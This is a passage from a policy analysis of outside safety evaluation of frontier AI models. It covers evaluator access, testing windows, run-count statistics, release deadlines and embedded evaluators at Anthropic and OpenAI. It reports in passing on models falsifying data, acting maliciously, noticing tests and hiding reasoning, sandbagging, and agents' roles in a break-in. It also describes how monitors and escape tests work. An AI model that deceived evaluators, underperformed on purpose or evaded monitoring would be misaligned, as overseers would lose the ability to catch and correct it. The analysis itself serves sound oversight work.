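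A law could give independent evaluators the same access as a joint test, without the developer's consent. That would remove much of the joint test's advantage in the earlier break-even calculation, which assumed that a joint test catches more unsafe models because it has fuller access.

The EU's Code of Practice goes some way towards this for the companies that sign it. The Future of Life Institute's summary lists what outside evaluators should get, including activations, written reasoning, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data, and enough time and computing power. But the code's standard is "adequate" access, and these are only examples of it, so a developer can argue that a particular evaluator doesn't need them.

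Apollo Research wants official guidelines to define adequate access. It proposes a minimum that includes the model's written reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and versions with reduced safeguards. It also proposes "access parity", under which outside evaluators would get the same kinds of access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. For example, if the developer's staff can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators could do so too. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from these rules, but the o3 and Mythos Preview experiments support its claim that access through an interface alone isn't enough.

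Under parity, lawmakers wouldn't have to predict which methods will matter in two years. But a developer with shallow internal testing would owe outsiders only the same shallow access, and a company might avoid developing a revealing method so it wouldn't have to share it. A fixed minimum level of access reduces this problem, though someone would have to keep the minimum up to date.

Secrecy is a reasonable objection to compulsory access, both for developers, who worry about losing valuable designs, and for evaluators, who worry about exposing their test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluation needs to protect both parties. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss how to secure remote evaluations that give evaluators access beyond the interface. In the 2025 survey, Google DeepMind, xAI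 and Z.ai reported that they neither logged nor kept what evaluators typed, while OpenAI offered the same on request where technically feasible. A legal right of access would therefore need rules about what the developer may record and what the evaluator may take away.

A reluctant developer could also comply badly, for example by supplying a slightly different checkpoint or leaving a filter running. Evaluators would struggle to tell deliberate obstruction from a mistake. They could compare how the test version and the public model respond to the same harmless prompts, but only after the release.

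A law could require developers to give evaluators access before staff use a model widely. Outsiders could then find problems while the developer could still limit the model's use inside the company. xAI and Z.ai say they finished at least some of their outside tests by that point, so the requirement wouldn't be impossible to meet.

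## Speed: how long testing takes and what delay costs

Deep access is of limited use if an evaluator has it for only a few days. Apollo Research had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days before its release, and most outside evaluators whose testing times are public have had between three days and three weeks to test.

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the times that companies and evaluators had disclosed by April 2026. The table shows most of them, plus Astra's from OpenAI's system card.

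| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside experts who attacked the model for OpenAI | About 2.5 months for the group; individual times unknown |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
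| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
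| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

miclchen had Claude Opus 4.6 do the research and spot-checked the results, so some entries may contain mistakes. The GPT-5 entry fits the two to three weeks that OpenAI reported to the Future of Life Institute. The two figures for o3 come from OpenAI and METR respectively, and they agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

Many other models had outside testers but no published testing time, so these cases may not be typical. The published times could be longer or shorter than usual, because developers have a reason to advertise a generous testing window and evaluators have a reason to publicise a short one.

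Testing periods have lengthened in some cases and shortened in others. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in the summer of 2025. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, less than three months later.

The EU's Code of Practice and the AEF-1 standard suggest at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for testing. The code describes this as appropriate for most serious risks and test methods, while AEF-1 says it is often necessary for substantially new systems. METR's work on GPT-5 came closest, but METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results only six days before the release.

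A short testing period can leave an evaluator without a formal assessment to report. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and had less time than that for testing. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

### Where the time goes

Running the tests takes up only part of the window. The table lists the other parts and how long each is likely to take under the two structures.

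| Part | Collaborative structure | Independent structure |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Fast once the parties have worked together before | Slower if someone has to assign an evaluator; faster if a law fixes the terms |
| Access | Fast if the developer is willing | Slower if the two sides dispute what the evaluator needs |
| Elicitation | Shorter, because the developer knows what suits its model | Longer if the evaluator has to work this out alone |
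| Runs | Depends on computing power | Depends on computing power |
| Analysis | Shorter when the developer can explain odd results | Longer if the evaluator has to investigate them alone |
| Developer's review | Longer if the developer can negotiate redactions | Shorter without a redaction right, but longer if the developer can appeal |
| Repair and retest | Repairs can start during the test | Repairs may have to wait for the formal result |

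An independent structure loses most of its time to access, elicitation and appeals. A law compelling developers to hand over documents and explain their models would recover some of that time, but removing the time for appeals would also remove a protection against mistaken results.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, describes a pilot system with three tiers of testing and estimates how long each takes. Light, automated tests take a few days to run, but checking the quality of the results and writing a report bring the total to one to two weeks. If those tests find something worrying, the institute moves to a tier with hand-built elicitation and some attacks by experts, which takes another one to two weeks. The most intensive tier can take several more weeks and may include studies of whether the model's help makes people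 better at a dangerous task.

Running all three tiers in order would therefore take more than a month for a worrying model. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, barely enough for the lightest tier. The institute called the tiers a work in progress, and its tools have presumably become faster since 2024, but the models have also become harder to test.

Evaluators usually need to start building tests well before they receive a model. UK AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy network, but OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute can still use the network to compare other companies' models, but it already needs a harder test for OpenAI's.

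It is easy to run out of time for the last part, repair and retest. UK AISI's experts found the weakness in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in only six hours, Transformer reported, but they couldn't verify OpenAI's repair. An evaluator can prove that a flaw exists with one successful attack but needs many failed attacks to show that flaws are rare.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, and runs are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So an evaluator that sees no misbehavior in *n* runs can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in less than about 3/*n* of runs.

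Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no failures. If each run takes four hours and the evaluator can do 50 at once, it needs 60 batches, which take 240 hours, or ten days. The evaluator must then analyse the results, and the developer must review them.

How long a test takes depends heavily on how many runs the evaluator can do at once. The same test takes 50 days with 10 runs at once and one day with 500. The developer normally provides this capacity before release, so by allowing more runs at once it can make the testing window much more useful without moving the launch date.

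Apollo's three days with Astra show how much an evaluator can do with high capacity. In its simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo did another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing in those. By the formula above, the failure rate with the warning was probably below 0.015%. Even if Apollo spent all three days on this task, the 30,000 runs average more than 400 an hour.

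This is a precise estimate of how Astra behaves in one simulation, but more runs of the same kind wouldn't have shown how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. To find that out, Apollo would have needed time to design different experiments, and extra computing power is a poor substitute for that time.

Smaller samples leave considerable uncertainty, even before accounting for evaluation awareness. Under UK AISI's clearer instructions, Astra acted maliciously in 2 of 500 runs, a rate of 0.4%, but the true rate in that simulation could plausibly be as high as 1.3%.

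Serious misbehaviour in ordinary work may be rare enough for a 3,000-run test to miss. In the replay of employees' coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, a rate of 0.063%. At that rate, an evaluator would expect about two failures in 3,000 runs and would have a 15% chance of seeing none. Whether 0.1% is an acceptable limit also depends on how many people use the model. If a model does a million tasks a day, a 0.1% failure rate means a thousand daily failures.

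### Deadlines and delay in other fields

A legal deadline would stop an evaluator from holding up a release indefinitely, but it might also lead to careless approvals. The best-known evidence comes from American drug regulation. In 1992 Congress set up a system in which drug companies pay fees and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to finish its reviews by set deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times.

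That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8, because the FDA withdraws few drugs. FDA staff disputed the finding in a letter to the journal, citing errors in the data. The researchers corrected their data and said the pattern remained. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues published another analysis that again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

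Haste is a plausible explanation, though difficult drugs also take longer to review, so more of them may reach the deadline. Either way, the pressure to meet a deadline could be stronger for AI, because Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would let a developer release its model if the government ran out of time, whereas a company still can't sell its drug if the FDA misses a deadline.

A better-designed clock would start only when the developer had delivered the final checkpoint, its safeguards and the documents the evaluator needs, and it would pause while the developer repaired a fault. Otherwise a developer could use up the evaluator's time by delivering late.

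The Pentagon's operational test office, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, has studied why military programmes run late. In reviews published in 2011 and 2014, it attributed many more delays to faults that tests had revealed than to difficulties in carrying out the tests. The office had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it looked at programmes that were already late. The distinction between the two causes is still useful, because skipping a test does not remove the fault.

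Frontier AI launches have been delayed both by the time a review takes and by what testing finds. GPT-5.6's full launch came about two weeks late while the government reviewed the model and its customers. GPT-6.1 Astra missed its October launch because of how it behaved in OpenAI's own tests, and with faster testing OpenAI would only have learned of the problem sooner.

### Who pays for a delay?

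A developer that delays a release for testing loses sales and may lose its lead. A month is a long time when competitors release new models every few months, and a developer that waits voluntarily bears these losses alone. A rule that made every developer wait equally would remove most of this disadvantage, except against foreign companies it didn't cover.

Delay may also hurt customers, who wait longer for a more useful product and meanwhile keep using an old model that can be less safe in some ways. Prompt injections are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that in its tests the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23% of them and Astra resisted 99.79%, so an attack was about 18 times as likely to succeed against Sol. Delaying Astra by a month would have left customers using the more vulnerable model for another month.

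But Astra was also far better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the same month would have given people more time to repair their systems. The value of a delay depends on how the developer, the evaluators and everyone else use it. A month is worth much more if evaluators spend it testing repaired safeguards than if the model waits in a queue.

### Who goes first

The queue for testing became a diplomatic issue in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which credits Politico with the story, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners,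 and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The request suggests a likely reason why UK AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September. Anthropic had announced that only American organisations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. This makes it less likely that Anthropic was punishing the institute for publishing embarrassing results.

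The policy can't have been a complete ban, at least at first. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a letter to a parliamentary committee in which UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The US government may have tested Astra earlier.

An agency that has to test second can end up not testing at all. Suppose American agencies take 30 days, the longest head start over other partners that the June executive order allows, and UK AISI then takes 20 business days (28 calendar days). Testing would take 58 days, compared with 30 if both started together. A developer that planned to launch on day 30 would have to postpone the launch or skip UK AISI's testing, and no law requires it to wait.

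The American argument for testing first has some merit when a model is very good at hacking, because a government that learns of a new danger to its own networks will want to repair them before more people get the model. But a few British testers on secure systems pose much less threat than the hundreds of organisations that may get early access as customers. The US could also have asked for a one-week head start and then let the two governments' tests overlap.

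A delay for UK AISI also deprives the developer and the American public of findings such as those from its supply-chain simulation.

The administration reportedly dropped the request within weeks. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again give UK AISI early access. Neither Trump's spokespeople nor the two companies immediately confirmed it. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, adds that the change also covered Google DeepMind and followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Evaluators need to hire staff and build tests months in advance, which is hard to plan when officials can reverse a decision within weeks.

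### Ways to save time

**Standing agreements** like CAISI's save the parties from negotiating from scratch for every model. But UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 despite its long relationship with Anthropic. An agreement would help more if it promised a minimum testing time and let the evaluator say publicly when the developer hadn't provided it. Developers might resist a fixed period because they often don't know when a model will be ready, but they could promise a number of days after delivery instead of a calendar date.

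**Early proxy versions** let evaluators start before the final model exists. They can use an earlier checkpoint to fix their tools, learn how the model works and look for promising attacks. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

Results from testing an unfinished model may not apply to the version that customers get. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) warns that a benchmark may not be informative until a model has had further training for its intended uses. Late changes can also fix a fault, as Anthropic said they did in Claude Opus 4, or introduce a new one.

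The evaluator can deal with this by repeating part of the test on the final version. If it did 3,000 clean runs on the proxy and has time for only 300 on the final model, the new runs alone rule out only failure rates above about 1%. To claim a lower rate, it needs reason to believe that the last stage of training didn't make the model worse. The developer's records of what it changed would be good evidence, so here too access saves time.

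Evaluators can also spend less time on models clearly behind the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum describes "relative" assessments, in which a developer compares a new model with one it has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on relevant benchmarks, longer tests of its capabilities may add little. But a generally weaker model may still be better at one dangerous task, and developers can learn little about a model's behaviour from these comparisons.

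**Continuous testing** goes further, because the evaluator tests checkpoints throughout training and after release. The evaluator can spread its work over months, and the developer can learn of problems while it can still change the training. UK AISI's tiers suit this approach, since the institute could run light automated tests on every major checkpoint and use the results to decide when to start heavier ones. The institute has acknowledged that it doesn't know how often light tests miss a danger that heavier tests would catch. A model could also avoid triggering the heavier tests by deliberately underperforming.

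Continuous testing would use much more of the evaluators' time, some of it on models the developer never releases. The developer would also see the tests more often and might train its models to do well on them, and more people would have access to valuable unreleased models. It wouldn't eliminate the last-minute rush, because someone would still have to check the final safeguards.

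## Evaluators working inside the developer

An evaluator that tests a model throughout its training has to work closely with the people training it. Embedded assessments make this possible by giving evaluators access to the developer's internal systems, documents and staff. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to organise this work. Most of the group are at GovAI, an AI policy research institute. They wrote the paper in September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to host embedded evaluators but before either company had announced its terms.

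One argument for having evaluators work on site is that it can make a developer's secrets safer. A remote evaluator needs credentials that work over the internet, which someone could steal. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they got no sensitive information. An evaluator who uses a company laptop under supervision poses a smaller risk, so the developer can show them more.

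### The first engagements

Evaluators carried out at least three short engagements of this kind in the first eight months of 2026.

| When | Developer | Evaluators | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | One METR researcher | Three weeks | Part of the company's monitoring of its own AI agents |
| July and August | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | Six days over three visits | How OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in |
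| 21 July to 11 August | OpenAI | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | Three weeks | OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents |

Both reviews of internal monitoring found weaknesses.

The Hugging Face investigation was supposed to take two days. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, METR and Redwood found gaps in the data, and OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues put the cost of this analysis at roughly $400,000. Although the investigators worked in OpenAI's offices, they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

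### What embedded evaluators could examine

Charnock and colleagues focus on the developer's own use of AI, because staff may give an unreleased model demanding work and broad permissions before any outsider has tested it. They want assessments to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls that restrict those agents, and the models' alignment.

Evaluators would test monitoring by checking how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, how reliably they catch harmful behaviour, and whether a warning reaches a reviewer in time. They could test security controls by telling a capable model to try to escape its isolated environment, or by seeing whether it could obtain passwords and computing power that its task doesn't require.

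Alignment is the area most relevant to release decisions. A model may show signs of scheming partway through training and then stop showing them because it has learned to hide its reasoning. A test of the final checkpoint would miss this. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Apollo Research proposes outside reviews of training runs, in which evaluators would examine intermediate checkpoints, training data, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs.

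A developer's own tests can also miss problems. Charnock and colleagues cite "Hacker-Opus", an Anthropic model that had learned to seek reward. Anthropic's automated alignment tests didn't detect severe misalignment in it, although it was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An embedded team could try different tests on such a model and ask the company's researchers whether they expect their current methods to work in three, six or twelve months.

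Evaluators would draw on internal systems, staff and documents, and check each against the others. For example, an incident log might show that someone reviewed a warning within an hour, while the engineer on duty remembers that nobody read it properly. Staff also know things that nobody has written down, but some may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see.

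The paper also recommends access parity, which here means giving evaluators the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The developer would grant evaluators' requests for further information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them.

### How long evaluators stay

A fixed-length visit is easy to plan, but it is hard to judge how long an assessment will take until the evaluators understand the systems. The Hugging Face investigation took three times as long as planned. If OpenAI had refused the extra visits, METR and Redwood would have had to report on incomplete data. Evaluators could instead stay until they complete an agreed set of tests, although they and the developer might disagree about when the work is finished.

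Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, because developers change their models, monitors and permissions so often that findings quickly go out of date. Evaluators who stay can also check whether the developer has fixed the problems they found. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they published their summary in October, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

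Where continuous assessment isn't yet possible, the paper suggests regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. Regular reviews prevent a developer from inviting evaluators only when it expects a good result, but they also give it time to tidy up beforehand. Extra reviews depend on the developer reporting the triggering event. Surprise inspections, already used in nuclear safeguards and food hygiene, would deal with both problems. They are harder to arrange at an AI company that has to vet visitors and prepare secure devices, and a company is less likely to agree to them voluntarily.

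Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year may become too sympathetic to them. The evaluation organisation could rotate the evaluators, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems. It could also have colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings, which seems a better use of scarce experts.

### Reports and escalation

The paper proposes that the developer and the evaluators agree on access, security, independence and legal protection before the work begins. Evaluators would keep editorial control of their reports and take no payment that depends on the findings. The developer would promise not to sue them for good-faith testing within the agreed scope, and the contract would preserve their rights as whistleblowers.

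Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions. The developer would then publish its plans for each recommendation, with reasons for any it rejected. The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block a report. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the public would lose the reports it most needs.

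A serious finding also has to reach someone who can act on it. METR's report on its work at Anthropic in March described no procedure to follow if the company refused to fix a problem. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators report to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They hope that evaluators will later be able to go to a government agency if the company's own governance fails, but expect this to be hard to set up while the assessments are voluntary.

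The paper doesn't say which findings should trigger escalation, though it acknowledges that the question is important. Without an agreed trigger, evaluators and managers could argue about whether a concern was serious enough for the board while the company went ahead with a launch. If the board did hear about the concern, it could stop the launch, but the evaluators could only ask it to do so.

### What embedded assessment costs

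Evaluators inside a company may learn trade secrets unrelated to their work, for instance by overhearing a conversation. The developer can keep them away from other projects, check what they take out of the building, and bar them by contract from joining a competitor for a time. With strong enough restrictions, they might leak less than the company's own staff, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

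Legal risk is harder to control. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the company to hand over a report that its security consultant had written. An AI developer that invites evaluators may similarly create documents that are later used against it in court, while a competitor that refuses evaluators creates no such documents. Charnock and colleagues concede that this could discourage companies from taking part while participation is voluntary. They think developers will mostly have to accept the risk, since an assessment that couldn't reveal anything embarrassing would be of little use.

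The work also takes staff time, which is probably a heavier burden for evaluators than for developers. Few organisations can do it, and they may have to move staff from pre-deployment tests, so more scrutiny inside one company could mean less testing of another company's model before release. Charnock and colleagues believe the benefits substantially outweigh all these drawbacks. The first engagements support this view for monitoring, but nobody had tried a full assessment of security controls or of a developer's alignment methods when the paper was written.

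### Who controls the findings

Evaluators had worked under quite different publication terms before the autumn of 2026. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR publicly listed what it had redacted. The list included details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI, and he said that none of this affected the conclusions. METR (2026) went further in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted report and judged the company's redactions against four criteria, which gave readers an outside opinion of what had been withheld.

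The companies participating in METR's risk report covering February and March 2026 decided which of their private information METR could disclose, but they couldn't veto the report. The monitoring review at OpenAI that summer restricted publication more. OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

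The report on the Hugging Face break-in shows how a developer can influence evaluators without changing their conclusions. METR and Redwood edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing they considered important. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had shaped some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Few evaluators are so open about this pressure, and a contract guaranteeing editorial control wouldn't remove it.

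In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The parties had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

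Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential information as it usually did, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

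These replies are broadly consistent with Reuters' account. A right to approve a new evaluator's report gives the developer strict control over it, and a right to redact confidential information can also be very broad if the developer decides what is confidential. Reuters saw one existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Some secrets are also relevant to safety. For example, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to measure whether a change in a model's architecture makes its reasoning harder to monitor, but a developer would badly want to hide the architecture from competitors.

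More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and the limits of their access. Anthropic announced more generous terms the next day. Public pressure may have contributed, but one source told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted by 8 October, before the story appeared.

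### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is creating for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and access much like an employee's.

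Only METR is in the highest tier, with six staff. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review. This is a reasonable way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic in its first report.

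OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI models, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

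The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those at OpenAI. Apollo has published the most detail about OpenAI's terms, and the other three agreements may differ from Apollo's.

| | Anthropic, since October 2026 | OpenAI, since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Office space, company laptops and tools similar to those of internal risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected checkpoints, code, training data, monitoring systems and documents, depending on the evaluator's task |
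| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with alignment colleagues | Approved staff; evaluators can ask to speak to others |
| Publication | No approval needed | Apollo will publish two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not findings OpenAI merely dislikes; Apollo can explain the effect |
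| Escalation | No formal route announced | No formal route announced |

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the things Anthropic can redact. Companies have good reasons to protect all three. Redacting architectural details is most likely to matter for safety, because it could prevent METR from explaining why a new model had become harder to monitor. METR could still tell readers that Anthropic had removed something important.

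Under OpenAI's terms, a six-person Apollo team is to work inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual rule from Apollo's announcement. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

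Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning during training. The rule would stop Apollo from publishing the claim if it were false, but also if it were true and there were no written record. Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, but readers wouldn't know whether the statement was trivial or alarming. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* adds that OpenAI can restrict Apollo's access for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property.

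The independence of the four organisations also varies. METR takes no payment for its assessments and will set its own priorities within the training run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but Goodfire isn't an ideal judge of OpenAI because OpenAI might still want to buy it.

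Some critics doubt that even Anthropic's arrangement is big enough. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Six isn't obviously a small number, since American nuclear plants may have as few as two resident inspectors, but those plants change slowly. METR's team has to follow systems that change all the time while also designing its own tests, so it will have to leave a lot unexamined. Its reports need to make clear what it didn't look at.

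### Sam Altman's promise

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of this, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them, which would probably deter an employee with a complaint about management.

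OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

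The access may well be deep, but it differs from an employee's, since OpenAI's employees don't normally need permission to talk to a colleague about work. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but he concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord and didn't mention that commitment. If OpenAI widens the access after this first phase, the November terms will look like a cautious start.

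OpenAI added to the suspicion when it fired three employees who had worked on safety. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

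Boise State Public Radio's story doesn't include OpenAI's reason for the dismissals, and nothing in it shows that the three lost their jobs for supporting outside evaluation. People a company has just fired may also judge it harshly. But Korbak knew from his own job how OpenAI treated outside evaluators, and the published terms confirm his main factual point, that access is tied to specific tasks. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could also make remaining staff less willing to speak frankly to evaluators.

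### Do embedded evaluators have a say over releases?

None of the announced terms lets an evaluator delay or stop a release, so the arrangements at both companies belong to the collaborative structure. The dispute in October was about whether a developer could veto a report, and nobody seems to have been negotiating over giving evaluators power over releases.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is fair regarding access, but bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't send them away. American meat inspection is an even clearer contrast. A plant can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, but Anthropic could still release its next model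 if METR withdrew its staff in protest.

Evaluators gain some indirect influence by publishing their findings, but even a harsh judgement may not affect a launch. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI speeding up AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a month later. It wasn't defying METR, which had criticised an argument about risk and hadn't warned against releasing those models, but no rule required Anthropic to repair the argument before its next launch.

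The timing of embedded work also limits its effect on releases. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can study a training run in progress without delaying the release. This makes the work easier for developers to accept, but also means a report can arrive after the launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so at that pace it could release another model during Apollo's four months. Apollo could raise a serious concern privately before then, and OpenAI would decide what to do.

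Embedded access should still improve the evidence available to developers, and it may make bad results harder to ignore. In the earlier invented example, a joint test caught 85% of unsafe models, and an independent test with a binding result caught 60%. Suppose embedding lets the joint test catch 95%. If the developer still overrides half of the adverse findings, the joint test stops only 47.5% of unsafe models, fewer than the independent test. To stop more, the developer would have to override less than about 37% of the findings. METR's right to publish without approval could reduce how often Anthropic overrides findings, since the company would have to explain its decisions publicly, but nobody has measured whether it does.

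## Ways to combine independence with collaboration

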